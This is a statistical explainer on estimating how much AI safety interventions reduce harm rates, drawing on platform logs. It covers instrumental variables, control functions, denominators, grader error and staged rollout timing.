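# Estimating the effect of a safety intervention on harm rates from platform logs: control functions, rollout timing and routing

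## Why raw comparisons of logs mislead, and what an instrument and a control function do

Companies that offer AI systems to the public keep changing them to reduce harm, for example by adding a filter, switching on a stricter response mode, or sending some conversations to a more cautious model. Each such change is a *safety intervention*. To estimate how much harm an intervention prevented, a company can start with the platform's log, a table with one row per message. Each row records the time, the account, the app version, the model and settings used, and a grade that marks the outcome as harmful or not. The *harm rate* is the number of harmful outcomes per 100,000 messages, with the definition of harm and the grading procedure held fixed.

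Estimating a safeguard's effect from such a table is a problem in causal inference, because it requires estimating what would have happened without the safeguard. The messages that received it usually differ from the rest in ways the log does not record, so comparing the two groups can mislead. Econometricians have worked on this kind of problem since the 1920s, and two of their tools are useful here. An *instrument* is a variable that shifts who gets the safeguard and has no other connection with harm. A rollout that switches the safeguard on for randomly chosen accounts can supply one. A *control function* is an extra term in the harm regression that stands in for the unrecorded reasons why some users got the safeguard and others did not.

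Platforms already publish estimates of this type. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations*, a post from October 2025, estimated from recent production traffic that an update to GPT-5 reduced responses that fell short of the desired behavior in difficult mental health conversations by 65%. It also estimated that about 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The 65% figure is a causal claim, because OpenAI attributes the fall to the update rather than to a change in who was writing to ChatGPT or what they wrote about. Failure rates on test sets cannot replace log data here, because OpenAI built its test sets on these topics around cases that its models handled badly, and it warns that the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic."

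### Potential outcomes and endogenous treatment

Each user $i$ has two *potential outcomes*, the harm rate $Y_i(1)$ if the safeguard covers that user's messages and the harm rate $Y_i(0)$ if it does not. The effect of the safeguard on user $i$ is $Y_i(1)-Y_i(0)$, and the *average effect* is the mean of this difference over the population. Let $D_i$ be 1 if the user's messages received the safeguard and 0 if they did not. The log shows $Y_i(1)$ for users with $D_i=1$ and $Y_i(0)$ for the others, never both for the same user. The notation is valid only if one user's exposure does not affect other users' harm rates, which may not hold where people share prompts that get around a filter.

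The raw comparison subtracts the harm rate of unexposed users from that of exposed users. Adding and subtracting one term splits it in two:

$$E[Y\mid D=1]-E[Y\mid D=0]=E[Y(1)-Y(0)\mid D=1]+\big(E[Y(0)\mid D=1]-E[Y(0)\mid D=0]\big)$$

The first part is the effect on the users who got the safeguard. The part in brackets is the difference in harm that would have existed between the two groups if neither had got the safeguard. When exposure depends on unrecorded causes of harm, the part in brackets is not zero, and economists call the treatment *endogenous*.

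Confounding arises on an AI platform in two ways, and the first comes from the platform's own decisions. A safety team puts a safeguard where it expects trouble. Medical researchers call this pattern confounding by indication. Doctors give the stronger treatment to the sicker patients, which makes the treatment look worse than it is. Sjoding, Luo and colleagues (2015), in *When do confounding by indication and inadequate risk adjustment bias critical care*, simulated studies of intensive care patients to see how far poor adjustment for severity can lead researchers to call a treatment useless or even harmful. Automated routing has the same effect. A router learns from logs that an earlier routing policy produced, and *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) lists query difficulty, user group and the routing strategy itself as sources of confounding in such logs.

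Users pick a model, word the prompt, and decide whether to update the app. Imbens (2014), in *Instrumental Variables*, traces the gap between statistics and economics to this kind of choice. Statisticians began with plots of land, where the researcher chooses the fertilizer, while economists began with people, whose differences affect which treatment they choose. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (2026) applies the idea to language models by assuming an unobserved "user state" that affects both the choice of model and the outcome. In its design, a randomized experiment and simulated outputs identify the quantity of interest, and the self-selected logs only make the estimate more precise.

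The two kinds of selection can bias the raw comparison in opposite directions. The safeguard looks less effective than it is if a platform covers its riskiest accounts first, and more effective than it is if people with harmful plans avoid the stricter model. We can't tell from the raw difference alone which bias is larger.

### A running example

Suppose a platform adds a stricter response mode. Some accounts always get it because an abuse team marked them earlier. Others get it only if a *rollout flag*, a switch in the platform's settings, is on for them. The rest run old versions of the app that cannot support the mode. The platform turns the rollout flag on for a random half of users in every group. Everyone sends the same number of messages, so shares of users are also shares of messages. The harm rates in this example are invented.

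| Group | Share of users | Gets the mode | Harm rate without it | Harm rate with it | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged accounts | 20% | always | 150 | 90 | −60 |
| Rollout group | 40% | if the rollout flag is on | 60 | 30 | −30 |
| Old app versions | 40% | never | 20 | 16 | −4 |

The mode helps every group. Its average effect is $0.2(-60)+0.4(-30)+0.4(-4)=-25.6$ harms per 100,000 messages.

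To an analyst who has data only on exposure and harm, the mode appears dangerous. The exposed users are the flagged accounts, with 90 harms per 100,000 messages, and an equally large half of the rollout group, with 30, so they average 60. The unexposed users are the other half of the rollout group, with 60, and twice as many users of old apps, with 20, so they average 33.3. Exposed users therefore average 26.7 more harms per 100,000 messages. The formula above explains the difference. The mode reduces harm by 45 among the users who got it, but without it they would have averaged 105, which is 71.7 more than the unexposed users, so their rate is still higher after the reduction.

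*RAW* (2026) estimates the effect of a language model's refusals from conversation logs by comparing like with like. The method needs two conditions: no unobserved confounding once the recorded features $X$ are equal, and overlap, $0<\Pr(D=1\mid X)<1$, meaning that users with the same features sometimes get the treatment and sometimes do not. Both are plausible for refusals because a model that samples its answers at random will refuse a prompt on one occasion and comply with a near-duplicate on another. A mode tied to an account's history does not vary at random in this way. In the example, every flagged account has the mode and no old app does, so overlap fails in both groups even if the log records group membership. If the log does not record membership, the analyst cannot form the groups at all.

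### The rollout flag as an instrument

The log still contains one random element, the rollout flag. Let $Z_i=1$ if the flag is on for user $i$. The flag is the *assignment*, what the user was set to receive, while $D_i$ is the *exposure*, what the user's messages actually received. Let $D_i(1)$ and $D_i(0)$ be the exposure the user would have with the flag on and off. The flag is a usable instrument if four conditions hold.

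*Relevance* requires the flag to change exposure, meaning $E[D\mid Z=1]\neq E[D\mid Z=0]$. We can confirm this directly from the log. In the example, exposure rises from 0.2 to 0.6.

*Independence* requires the flag to be unrelated to users' underlying risk. Suppose for now that harm can depend on both the flag and exposure, written $Y_i(z,d)$. Then $Z_i$ must be independent of all four values $Y_i(z,d)$ and of $D_i(0)$ and $D_i(1)$. Assigning the flag at random guarantees this, but starting the rollout with the most cautious customers violates it.

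*Exclusion* requires the flag to affect harm only by changing exposure: $Y_i(0,d)=Y_i(1,d)$ for $d=0$ and $d=1$. Imbens calls this the most critical condition and typically the most controversial. Assigning the flag by coin flip does not guarantee it. For example, if the same flag also turns on a new button for reporting bad answers, harm may change among users whose exposure stayed the same.

*Monotonicity* requires that the flag never reduce anyone's exposure, so $D_i(1)\geq D_i(0)$ for every user. Imbens and Angrist (1994), in *Identification and Estimation of Local Average Treatment Effects*, give a case where it probably fails. Two officials screen applicants for a social program, and one admits more people than the other. If the official is the instrument, monotonicity requires the lenient one to accept everyone the strict one would have accepted, which is unlikely if they weigh several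 criteria differently. Monotonicity would be doubtful for the same reason if the instrument were assignment to one of two routers with different rules.

Users can be grouped by how the flag affects whether they have the mode. *Always-takers* have the mode whether the flag is on or off, *never-takers* never have it, and *compliers* have it only when the flag is on. Monotonicity rules out a fourth type, users who lose the mode when the flag comes on. With independence as well, we can calculate the share of each remaining type from the log. With the flag off, 20% of users have the mode, so 20% are always-takers. With the flag on, 40% lack it, so 40% are never-takers. The remaining 40% are compliers. We can't identify every user's type, because a user who has the mode with the flag on could be an always-taker or a complier.

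Now compare users by flag and ignore exposure. With the flag on, the harm rate is $0.2(90)+0.4(30)+0.4(20)=38$. With it off, the rate is $0.2(90)+0.4(60)+0.4(20)=50$. Under independence and exclusion, the difference between the two is

$$E[Y\mid Z=1]-E[Y\mid Z=0]=E\big[(D(1)-D(0))\,(Y(1)-Y(0))\big]$$

The factor $D(1)-D(0)$ is zero for always-takers and never-takers, who drop out, and one for compliers. So the fall of 12 comes entirely from compliers, spread over the whole population. Dividing by their share gives the effect per complier:

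$$\frac{\text{harm rate, flag on}-\text{harm rate, flag off}}{\text{exposure, flag on}-\text{exposure, flag off}}=\frac{38-50}{0.6-0.2}=\frac{-12}{0.4}=-30$$

This is the *complier effect*, which Imbens and Angrist named the local average treatment effect. It matches the rollout group's row in the table, even though the analyst never knew who was in that group.

The proof needs monotonicity because $D(1)-D(0)$ is −1 for a user whom the flag pushes out of the mode, so that user's effect enters with the wrong sign. Suppose a tenth of all users, drawn from the flagged accounts and the old apps, lost the mode when the flag came on, and that the mode had prevented 120 harms per 100,000 of their messages. Their loss would add 12 to the harm rate under the flag and exactly cancel the compliers' gain, so the flag would seem to have no effect even though the mode protected everyone.

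A flu vaccine experiment that Imbens reanalyzes shows how a raw comparison and an instrument can give different answers. Researchers sent randomly chosen physicians a letter urging flu vaccination and followed 2,861 patients. In Imbens's table of counts, 8.5% of both vaccinated and unvaccinated patients went to hospital with flu-related illness, so the raw comparison shows no benefit from the vaccine. But the letter raised vaccination from 18.9% to 30.8% and lowered hospital visits from 9.3% to 7.8%, which implies about 12 percentage points fewer visits among compliers. This estimate is somewhat suspect, because the same counts imply an impossible hospitalization rate of about −0.5% for vaccinated compliers. Either chance produced that rate or a condition fails. Imbens cautions that the data may conflict with exclusion, since the letter may also have led physicians to do more for their patients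 than vaccinate them.

Even when all four conditions hold, the complier effect of −30 differs from the average effect of −25.6. The log contains flagged accounts only with the mode and old apps only without it, so the harm rate each group would have had in the opposite case has to come from another source. Researchers have derived the bounds that the four conditions alone place on the average effect. In the example, these are about −20,000 and +40,000 per 100,000 messages. They are this wide because the log can't rule out, for example, that every message from a flagged account would have been harmful without the mode. The complier effect would equal the average effect if the mode affected every user equally, but here its effect is fifteen times larger for flagged accounts than for old apps, roughly as expected of a safeguard that acts on risky messages.

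### The linear control function

The instrumental variable method uses the part of exposure that the flag explains, while a control function starts from the part that the flag leaves unexplained. *On Instrumental Variables Estimation of Causal Odds Ratios* (2012) defines a control function as a variable that, when held fixed, makes exposure independent of the unmeasured causes it shares with the outcome. If the flag doesn't explain why a user has the mode, there must be some other reason, which may also be related to the user's risk.

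Imbens and Wooldridge (2007), in *Control Function and Related Methods*, derive the linear version in a few lines. Begin with two equations:

$$Y=\alpha+\beta D+u,\qquad D=\pi_0+\pi_1Z+v$$

In the first, $u$ collects every other cause of harm. The second is a regression of exposure on the flag, and $v$ is its error, uncorrelated with $Z$ by construction. The instrument conditions make $Z$ uncorrelated with $u$ as well. So if $D$ is correlated with $u$, the correlation must run through $v$. Split $u$ into the part that moves with $v$ and a remainder, $u=\rho v+\varepsilon$, where $\rho=E[uv]/E[v^2]$, and substitute:

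$$Y=\alpha+\beta D+\rho v+\varepsilon$$

The remainder $\varepsilon$ is uncorrelated with $v$ by definition, and with $Z$ because $u$ and $v$ are both uncorrelated with $Z$. Since $D$ is a linear combination of $Z$ and $v$, it is also uncorrelated with $\varepsilon$, so ordinary least squares on this equation recovers $\beta$. The analyst does not observe $v$ but can use the residual $\hat v$ from the exposure regression instead.

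In the running example the first regression gives a fitted exposure of $\hat D=0.2+0.4Z$. The log then has four kinds of user.

| Rollout flag | Has the mode | Share of users | Harm rate | Residual $\hat v$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | yes | 10% | 90 | 0.8 |
| Off | no | 40% | 40 | −0.2 |
| On | yes | 30% | 50 | 0.4 |
| On | no | 20% | 20 | −0.6 |

Harm climbs with the residual. Regressing harm on exposure and the residual together gives

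$$\hat Y=56-30D+68\hat v$$

The coefficient on exposure was +26.7 in the raw comparison. With the residual in the equation it is −30, the same number as before.

The match is no accident of the example. The standard way to compute an instrumental variables estimate is *two-stage least squares*: regress exposure on the instrument, then regress harm on the fitted exposure $\hat D$ instead of $D$. With one on/off instrument this gives the ratio $-12/0.4$. Stringham (2025), in *Control-function models in Stata*, has the shortest argument for why the control function must agree. Exposure is the sum of its fitted value and its residual, $D=\hat D+\hat v$. Putting that into the control function regression gives

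$$Y=\alpha+\beta\hat D+(\beta+\rho)\hat v+\varepsilon$$

Least squares makes fitted values and residuals uncorrelated in the sample, so dropping $\hat v$ from this equation does not change the coefficient on $\hat D$. The remaining equation is the second stage of two-stage least squares.

The rewritten equation also explains the raw difference, which is an average of the coefficients on $\hat D$ and $\hat v$, weighted by each term's share of the variance in exposure. In the example, the coefficient on $\hat D$ is −30 and the coefficient on $\hat v$ is $-30+68=38$. The flag accounts for a sixth of the variance and the residual for the other five sixths, so the raw difference is $\tfrac16(-30)+\tfrac56(38)=26.7$. It is positive because most of the variation in exposure is the contaminated variation in the residual, not the clean variation from the flag.

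This equality follows from algebra alone, so it holds even where the residual describes selection badly. The fitted equation predicts a harm rate of 80.4 for users who have the mode with the flag off, and their true rate is 90, but the coefficient on exposure is still −30. The coefficient also has the same interpretation as the instrumental variables estimate. The equation contains a single $\beta$ for everyone, but when effects differ across users, as they do here, the coefficient is the complier effect.

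In a linear model, the residual mainly adds a test of whether exposure was endogenous. If $\rho$ is zero, it was not, and the raw comparison would have been sound. In the example, $\rho$ is 68. Stringham advises using plain instrumental variables whenever the two estimates are the same, unless the analyst wants that test.

### Why the two methods part in nonlinear models

Harm is a rare, yes-or-no outcome, so analysts often prefer a logistic, probit or exponential model to a linear one. These models keep predicted rates from falling below zero, and an exponential model expresses a safeguard's effect as a proportional reduction in harm. However, the algebra above no longer holds for these models, because it depended on exposure entering additively.

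Plugging fitted values into a nonlinear model, in imitation of two-stage least squares, can bias the estimate even when there is no selection to correct. Econometricians call this the "forbidden regression." Suppose a safeguard halves every user's harm rate and exposure is unrelated to risk. With the flag on, 60% of users are exposed, and harm is $0.6(0.5)+0.4(1)=0.7$ of its unprotected level. With the flag off, 20% are exposed, and harm is 0.9 of that level. An analyst who puts the fitted exposures, 0.6 and 0.2, into an exponential model solves $m^{0.4}=0.7/0.9$ for the multiplier $m$ and gets 0.53. The estimated cut is therefore 47%, when the true cut is 50%. More data will not remove this error, because the average of a curved function differs from the function of the average.

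The control function avoids this particular error by keeping actual exposure in the equation and adding the residual. *Estimating Causal Effects with Observational Data* (2025) notes that health economists call this procedure two-stage residual inclusion. In *Two-stage residual inclusion estimation*, Terza, Basu and Rathouz (2008) showed that the procedure converges on the true value in a general class of parametric models, whereas substituting fitted values does not.

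A control function needs stronger assumptions in a nonlinear model than in a linear one. In a linear model, the errors only have to be uncorrelated with the instrument. In a nonlinear model, they normally have to be fully independent of it, and the analyst has to state how unobserved risk varies with the residual. For models in which exposure has a curved effect on the outcome, Guo and Small (2016) show in *Control Function Instrumental Variable Estimation of Nonlinear Causal Effect Models* that the control function estimate equals a two-stage least squares estimate with extra instruments. It can be more than ten times as efficient as ordinary two-stage least squares if those extra instruments are valid, but if they are not, it converges on the wrong answer while ordinary two-stage least squares still converges on the right one.

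*Non-compliance and missing data in health economic evaluation* (2019) argues that residual inclusion generally misses the complier effect in logistic models. Odds ratios are *non-collapsible*, which means that the odds ratio among people of equal risk differs from the one in the whole population even without confounding. Adding the residual therefore changes the quantity that the coefficient measures. This matters much less for harm as rare as 50 in 100,000, because odds and probabilities are then almost equal. The assumption about the residual matters more. *Plausibly Exogenous Instruments in Probit Models* (2026) compares two control function estimators for yes-or-no outcomes, finds that neither set of assumptions contains the other, and calls the choice between them "a modeling decision."

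That assumption is least plausible for on/off exposure, because the residual of an on/off variable cannot be independent of the instrument. *Control Function Methods in Applied Econometrics* (Wooldridge, 2015) calls the approach "more controversial" for discrete treatments in nonlinear models. Some economists favor a simpler option, which Imbens and Wooldridge mention, of fitting a straight line by two-stage least squares even though the outcome is yes or no. With a random flag and no other variables in the equation, as in the running example, the straight-line form introduces no error because the line passes exactly through the two harm rates, 50 and 38, that the flag produces.

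## Choosing the treatment, the unit and the measure of harm

The estimate of −30 in the running example depends on choices made before estimation: what counts as getting the mode, what the harm rate divides by, and how the platform decides that a reply was harmful. Different choices give different estimates from the same log. Drug regulators met this problem in clinical trials, and the US FDA's *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021) advises defining the *estimand*, the exact effect of interest, before choosing a method to estimate it. For AI harms, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) suggest a template question in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*: among which people or conversations, given what opportunity for harm, how many harmful events happen in what period?

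### Assignment or exposure

Turning the flag on lowered the whole platform's harm rate from 50 to 38. This fall of 12 is the effect of assignment, which trial statisticians call the *intention-to-treat* effect. Dividing the change of −12 by the share of compliers gives the effect of exposure, −30. A company needs the effect of assignment to judge what the rollout achieved, old apps included, and the effect of exposure to judge whether the mode itself works.

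The assignment effect requires fewer assumptions because estimating it doesn't use exposure. It needs independence, but not exclusion or monotonicity. If the flag also turned on a button for reporting bad answers, −12 would still be the effect of the flag, including the button, but −30 would no longer be the effect of the mode. However, the assignment effect depends on how much of the rollout group the flag works for. If it had worked for only a random half of the group, the assignment effect would have been −6, but the effect per complier would still have been −30.

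With either choice, users stay in the arm that the flag put them in. If some people dislike the mode and quit, dropping them from the analysis makes the flag-on group more patient than the other, so the two are no longer comparable. The FDA guidance treats stopping a treatment as an event the estimand has to cover, separate from missing data.

Exposure also needs a definition that does not depend on what the user writes. For a filter, this means counting every message sent while the filter is active as exposed, not just the messages it blocks. After the filter blocks a request, the user may reword it, and the filter may let the new version through. If only blocked messages counted as exposed, the reworded message would count as unexposed even though the filter affected its wording, which would violate exclusion.

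### Messages, conversations and users

Messages are the easiest unit to count, but the messages in a conversation are not separate events. Suppose 100,000 messages make up 10,000 conversations, and 50 replies are harmful. One conversation in 200 contains a harmful reply if each is in a different conversation, but only one in 2,000 does if they cluster ten to a conversation. Some harm can't be traced to a single message, as when a chatbot agrees a little more with a delusion at every turn.

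In the running example, every user sent the same number of messages. A real safeguard can change that number, and so change the denominator of the harm rate. Suppose 1,000 users have no safeguard. The 200 heavy users send 500 messages each and get 100 harmful replies per 100,000 messages, while the 800 light users send 125 each and get 20 per 100,000. The platform then adds a tedious warning screen that drives people away but doesn't change any replies.

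| | Messages | Harmful replies | Per 100,000 messages | Per 1,000 assigned users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 200,000 | 120 | 60 | 120 |
| Half the heavy users leave | 150,000 | 70 | 46.7 | 70 |
| Half the light users leave | 150,000 | 110 | 73.3 | 110 |

Harm per message falls by 22% when heavy users leave, although the remaining users get the same replies as before. It rises by 22% when light users leave, while total harm falls. Harm per assigned user falls in both cases, because the number of assigned users stays the same when some leave. However, this measure counts harm as prevented even if the departed users now meet it on another platform.

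Safeguards change how much people write. In seven of the 13 combinations of model and user population that *RAW* could measure precisely, refusing the first request made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to send another message. One of the other estimates was in the opposite direction but unreliable, and the study attributes it to persistent users who retried the refused request. The outcome covers a single conversation, so it does not measure how many people left for good.

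Web companies know the denominator problem well. *A Dirty Dozen* (Dmitriev, Gupta and colleagues, 2017) describes a Microsoft experiment that opened links from the MSN home page in a new tab. The home page's average loading time rose by 8.3% because people no longer pressed the back button to return to it, so the fast reloads dropped out of the average. The paper recommends publishing the numerator and denominator next to every ratio. For a safeguard, these are harmful replies per assigned user and messages per assigned user. The paper also prefers computing each user's ratio first and then averaging over users, so that a few heavy users do not dominate. In the table's first row, this would give 36 instead of 60. The benefit for safety work is doubtful, since heavy users may account for most of the harm and a user who leaves before sending a message has no ratio.

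### Fixed prompts and the total effect

Users who stay may also change what they ask. Let $p_0(x)$ and $p_1(x)$ be the share of messages with prompt $x$ without and with the safeguard, and $h_0(x)$ and $h_1(x)$ the chance of a harmful reply to it. The change in harm per message then has two parts:

$$\sum_x p_1h_1-\sum_x p_0h_0=\sum_x p_0\,(h_1-h_0)+\sum_x (p_1-p_0)\,h_1$$

The left side is the *total effect*. The first sum on the right is the *fixed-prompt effect*, the change in replies to the prompts that people would have sent anyway. The second sum is the effect of the change in prompts.

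The compliers' harm rate could fall from 60 to 30 per 100,000 messages in the following way. Without the mode, 200 of every 100,000 messages are risky requests, and 30% of those get a harmful reply, which makes 60. With the mode, only 10% do, so harm on the same prompts would drop to 20, a fixed-prompt effect of −40. But some users reword a refused request and try again, which raises the number of risky requests to 300 and harm to 30. The total effect is therefore −30, which is what a platform measures when it assigns the flag by account. The platform can estimate the fixed-prompt effect by replaying logged prompts through both versions, but the estimate depends on which prompts it replays. For the 300 risky requests sent under the mode, harm falls from 90 to 30, an effect of −60.

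The best evidence on the size of such shifts comes from image generation. Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, asked 1,893 people to reproduce a picture with a randomly assigned version of DALL-E. People with DALL-E 3 got closer to the picture than people with DALL-E 2. Running the DALL-E 2 users' prompts on DALL-E 3 produced only 51% of that gain. The rest came from the different prompts, longer on average, that people wrote for the newer model. Here too, the split depends on the order of the steps. The newer prompts barely helped DALL-E 2, so changing the prompts first and the model second would attribute about 88% of the gain to the model. The experiment measured image quality, not harm, and is little guide to how far a safeguard would shift prompts, but it does show that people can adapt within a single 25-minute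 session.

Safety benchmarks run a fixed list of prompts and don't account for how common each prompt is. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 of them and proposes multiplying the share of prompts that a model fails to refuse by the frequency of such prompts in real use. Claude 3 Haiku refused similar shares of self-harm prompts (97.8%) and hateful prompts (95.1%), but the weighted figures imply about 1 unrefused self-harm prompt and 7 unrefused hateful prompts per 100,000 queries. Weighting brings a benchmark closer to a fixed-prompt effect on real traffic, but it cannot capture how users react.

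### OpenAI's production figures

The main published estimate of a safeguard's effect on live traffic is in OpenAI's October 2025 post. The company estimated that after it updated ChatGPT's default model on October 3, responses fell short of its guidelines 65% to 80% less often in three sensitive areas. It also published clinicians' ratings and test scores, which use different prompts and, in one case, a different baseline.

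| | Psychosis or mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of weekly users | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Share of messages | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Fall in failing responses, production traffic, against August's GPT-5 | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Fall in failing responses, hard conversations rated by clinicians, against GPT-4o | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Passing responses on hard test sets, August's GPT-5 and the update | 27%, 92% | 77%, 91% | 50%, 97% |

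On the hard test sets, failures fell by 89%, 61% and 94%. These effects were measured on fixed sets of prompts, and they vary with the prompts used. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports two more self-harm test sets, on which failures fell by 47% and 44%.

The production figures compare the update with the version of GPT-5 that OpenAI released on August 15. The post describes no group of users who kept the August version over the same weeks, so a change in what people wrote about, or in how the company detected sensitive conversations, could explain part of the fall. It also gives neither the failure rates nor margins of error. Around the same time, the company expanded access to crisis hotlines, rerouted sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones, and added reminders to take breaks. For suicide and self-harm, it credits the 65% fall to the improved model and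 "additional safeguards" together. Rerouting can also change which conversations count toward a model's failure rate.

When a harm is rare, even a large percentage reduction prevents few failures per message. If 10 in 100,000 messages show signs of psychosis or mania, a 65% cut prevents at most 6.5 failing responses per 100,000 messages, and that assumes the August model failed on all 10. The total number of failures can also rise while the rate falls. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that US conversations in which people sought support from chatbots about suicide or self-harm tripled from 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025. By their figures, the share that went badly fell from 60% to a third, but the number rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. They took the failure shares from OpenAI's results on hard conversations, so both totals are probably too high.

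It is also not always clear what counts as a failing response. The clinicians who rated responses for OpenAI agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time. If they all erred equally often and independently, each was right about 82% to 87% of the time. These were hard cases, and agreement on ordinary messages should be much higher, but human grades on such topics are an imperfect standard for checking a machine's grades.

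### How grading errors shrink the effect

Platforms have too many messages for people to read, so a language model usually does the grading. Its *sensitivity* $s$ is the share of harmful replies that it marks as harmful, and its *specificity* $c$ is the share of harmless replies that it marks as harmless. If the true harm rate is $\theta$, the log records

$$r=s\,\theta+(1-c)(1-\theta)$$

Suppose sensitivity is 80% and specificity 99.9%. With the flag off, the grader catches 40 of the 50 harmful replies per 100,000 and wrongly marks about 100 harmless ones, so the log records about 140. With the flag on, it catches 30.4 of the 38 and wrongly marks about 100 again, so the log records about 130. A real reduction of 24% therefore appears as 7%. The absolute fall is less distorted, at 9.6 per 100,000 instead of 12, because subtracting one rate from the other cancels the false alarms.

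The false positives cancel only if specificity is the same in both arms. Harmless replies outnumber harmful ones by about 2,000 to one, so even a tiny difference in specificity matters. If specificity dropped from 99.90% to 99.89% in the flag-on arm, the recorded rate there would rise by 10 per 100,000, which would more than offset the recorded fall of 9.6. If it rose to 99.91%, the recorded fall would roughly double.

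Pinterest faces the same arithmetic when it estimates each day what share of views goes to content that breaks its rules. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, point out that if 0.1% of views are violations, a false positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of all recorded violations false. When errors of this kind become large enough to matter, they solve the equation above for the true rate:

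$$\theta=\frac{r-(1-c)}{s+c-1}$$

In the example, $(130.4-100)/0.799$ recovers 38. The formula needs error rates for the same unit as the recorded rate. *Catching One in Five* (2026) found that a language model judging transaction agents in production had a sensitivity of only about 0.2. That sensitivity was measured on patterns of defects, so it could not properly correct a rate per conversational turn.

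The formula also requires knowing the specificity to within about a hundredth of a percentage point, which is hard to establish. It is easier to have people reread every reply the grader marks as harmful. If they remove all the false alarms, the recorded rates become 40 and 30.4, and the reduction is again 24%, because the same sensitivity multiplies both rates.

### Graders that react to the safeguard's style

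Random assignment makes the users in the two arms alike, but the replies they receive still differ in style. A stricter mode tends to apologize and warn more, and a grader may react to the tone. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) found that most of the language models it tested as safety judges preferred replies that began with an apology. In *Know Thy Judge* (2025), the share of harmful replies that one judge missed rose by 24 percentage points when the replies were rewritten as stories, while human judgments hardly changed. *Style Over Substance* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) found that most judges barely react to such changes, though some still do, and that telling judges to grade only the content greatly reduces the error.

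Suppose a mode makes replies more apologetic but no safer, and the grader's sensitivity drops from 80% to 60% on those replies. The compliers' true harm rate stays at 60, but their recorded rate falls by 12. Using the flag as an instrument cannot reveal this error. The flag affects grades only by changing exposure to the mode, so the exclusion restriction holds for grades, and the instrument correctly estimates the mode's effect on grades, not on harm.

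Annotators with high overall accuracy can still bias the estimated effect if they miss more events in one group than in the other. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) simulated a drug trial with a true effect of 1.0 on adverse events and two annotators of similarly high accuracy. The estimate was 0.37 with the annotator who missed events in the treatment group and 1.43 with the one who missed them in the control group.

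The first remedy is to use the same grader model version and instructions for both arms throughout the period. Otherwise an update to the grader midway through a rollout can look like an effect of the rollout. Dobi and colleagues keep the model version fixed where they can, and regrade the same sample when the measured rate jumps.

Blinding graders to the treatment arm also helps. The platform can mix replies from the two arms in random order and remove the date, model name and stock safety notices before grading. It can't hide everything, because tone can't be stripped out of a reply, and a notice with a crisis line may affect whether the reply was harmful.

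A human audit can correct errors that blinding misses, if people grade a random sample from each arm without knowing which arm it came from. The analyst then adds the average gap between human and machine grades in each arm to that arm's recorded rate. Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, explains why the arms need separate corrections. A pooled correction adds the same amount to both rates, so it cancels out of the difference. If $\delta_1$ and $\delta_0$ are the average gaps with the flag on and off, the pooled estimate remains wrong by $\delta_0-\delta_1$, however many labels people add. In the running example the gaps are −92.4 and −90, so the recorded fall of 9.6 is 2.4 smaller than the true fall of 12.

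Using the same error rates for both arms carries a similar risk. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compares two language models on biology questions, where the judges were much less reliable on one model's answers than on the other's. Correcting both models' scores with one set of error rates can reverse their ranking and produce a confidence interval that excludes the true value.

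The audit has to include replies the grader passed as well as those it marked, or it can't detect harm the grader missed. If the estimate uses a control function, the audit should also cover all four combinations of flag and exposure, because the coefficient on the residual depends on the harm rate in each.

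## When rollout timing can serve as an instrument

In the running example, the platform turns on the stricter mode by coin flip and changes nothing else. Few real releases work this way. Companies usually introduce a safeguard in steps, for reasons of caution, law or engineering, so some users get it before others. An analyst can use this difference in timing as an instrument if the rollout order was unrelated to users' risk and nothing else changed along with the safeguard.

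### How staged releases work

In a *staged rollout*, engineers turn a feature on for a small share of users and then raise the share in steps called ramps. *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (Zhao, Liu and Deb, 2019) describes such a system at Uber. Its sample schedule, for Android users in the US with one version of the app, covers 1%, 5%, 20%, 50% and 100% of them on successive days. Software monitors measures such as the share of sessions with a crash. If one gets worse, the developer or the system can turn the feature off for everyone, which is called a *rollback*.

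Xu, Duan and Huang report in *SQR* (2018) that a new feature at LinkedIn took an average of four ramps, of about six days each, to reach everyone. They advise keeping the feature at 50% of users, where the comparison is most precise, for at least a week, because a one-day test gives too much weight to heavy users. Some teams then withhold the feature from about 5% of users for a month or more, which is called a *long-term holdout*.

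Companies also stagger releases by region. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (January 2026) announced a system that estimates which ChatGPT accounts belong to minors and gives them extra protections. The EU was due to get it some weeks later than other places because of "regional requirements."

If the safeguard is part of the app, an app store controls the timing. Apple's *Release a version update in phases* describes a seven-day schedule that starts with a random 1% of users who have automatic updates, but anyone can install the new version manually at any time. On Google Play, the developer raises the percentage manually and can limit the release to certain countries, according to Google's *Release app updates with staged rollouts*. If the developer halts the release, users who already have the new version keep it.

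### Wave membership and calendar date

Suppose the platform turns the mode on for everyone on a Monday and the harm rate falls from 50 to 38 per 100,000 messages. Because everyone gets the mode on the same date, there are no users without it to compare against, and a news story, a school holiday or another release could explain the fall just as well.

Suppose the platform splits its users into *waves*, groups that get the mode on different dates. Until the last wave starts, some users have the flag on and others have it off on the same day. Comparing waves on a single day removes the influence of anything that affects them equally, such as the news. If the platform also randomizes the order of the waves, their users differ only by chance, although these differences can be large when the waves are a few countries.

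| Source of timing | Relevance | Independence | Exclusion | Monotonicity | Log fields that support the judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random flag | Strong if most apps support the mode | Holds by design | Fails if the flag also changes something else | Likely, unless the flag replaces a safeguard that some users had | Flag value with time, mode applied to each message |
| Random wave order | Strong until the last wave starts | Holds by design for same-day comparisons | Fails if a wave gets other changes too | Likely before the later wave starts, doubtful after | Planned and actual start dates, version of the safeguard |
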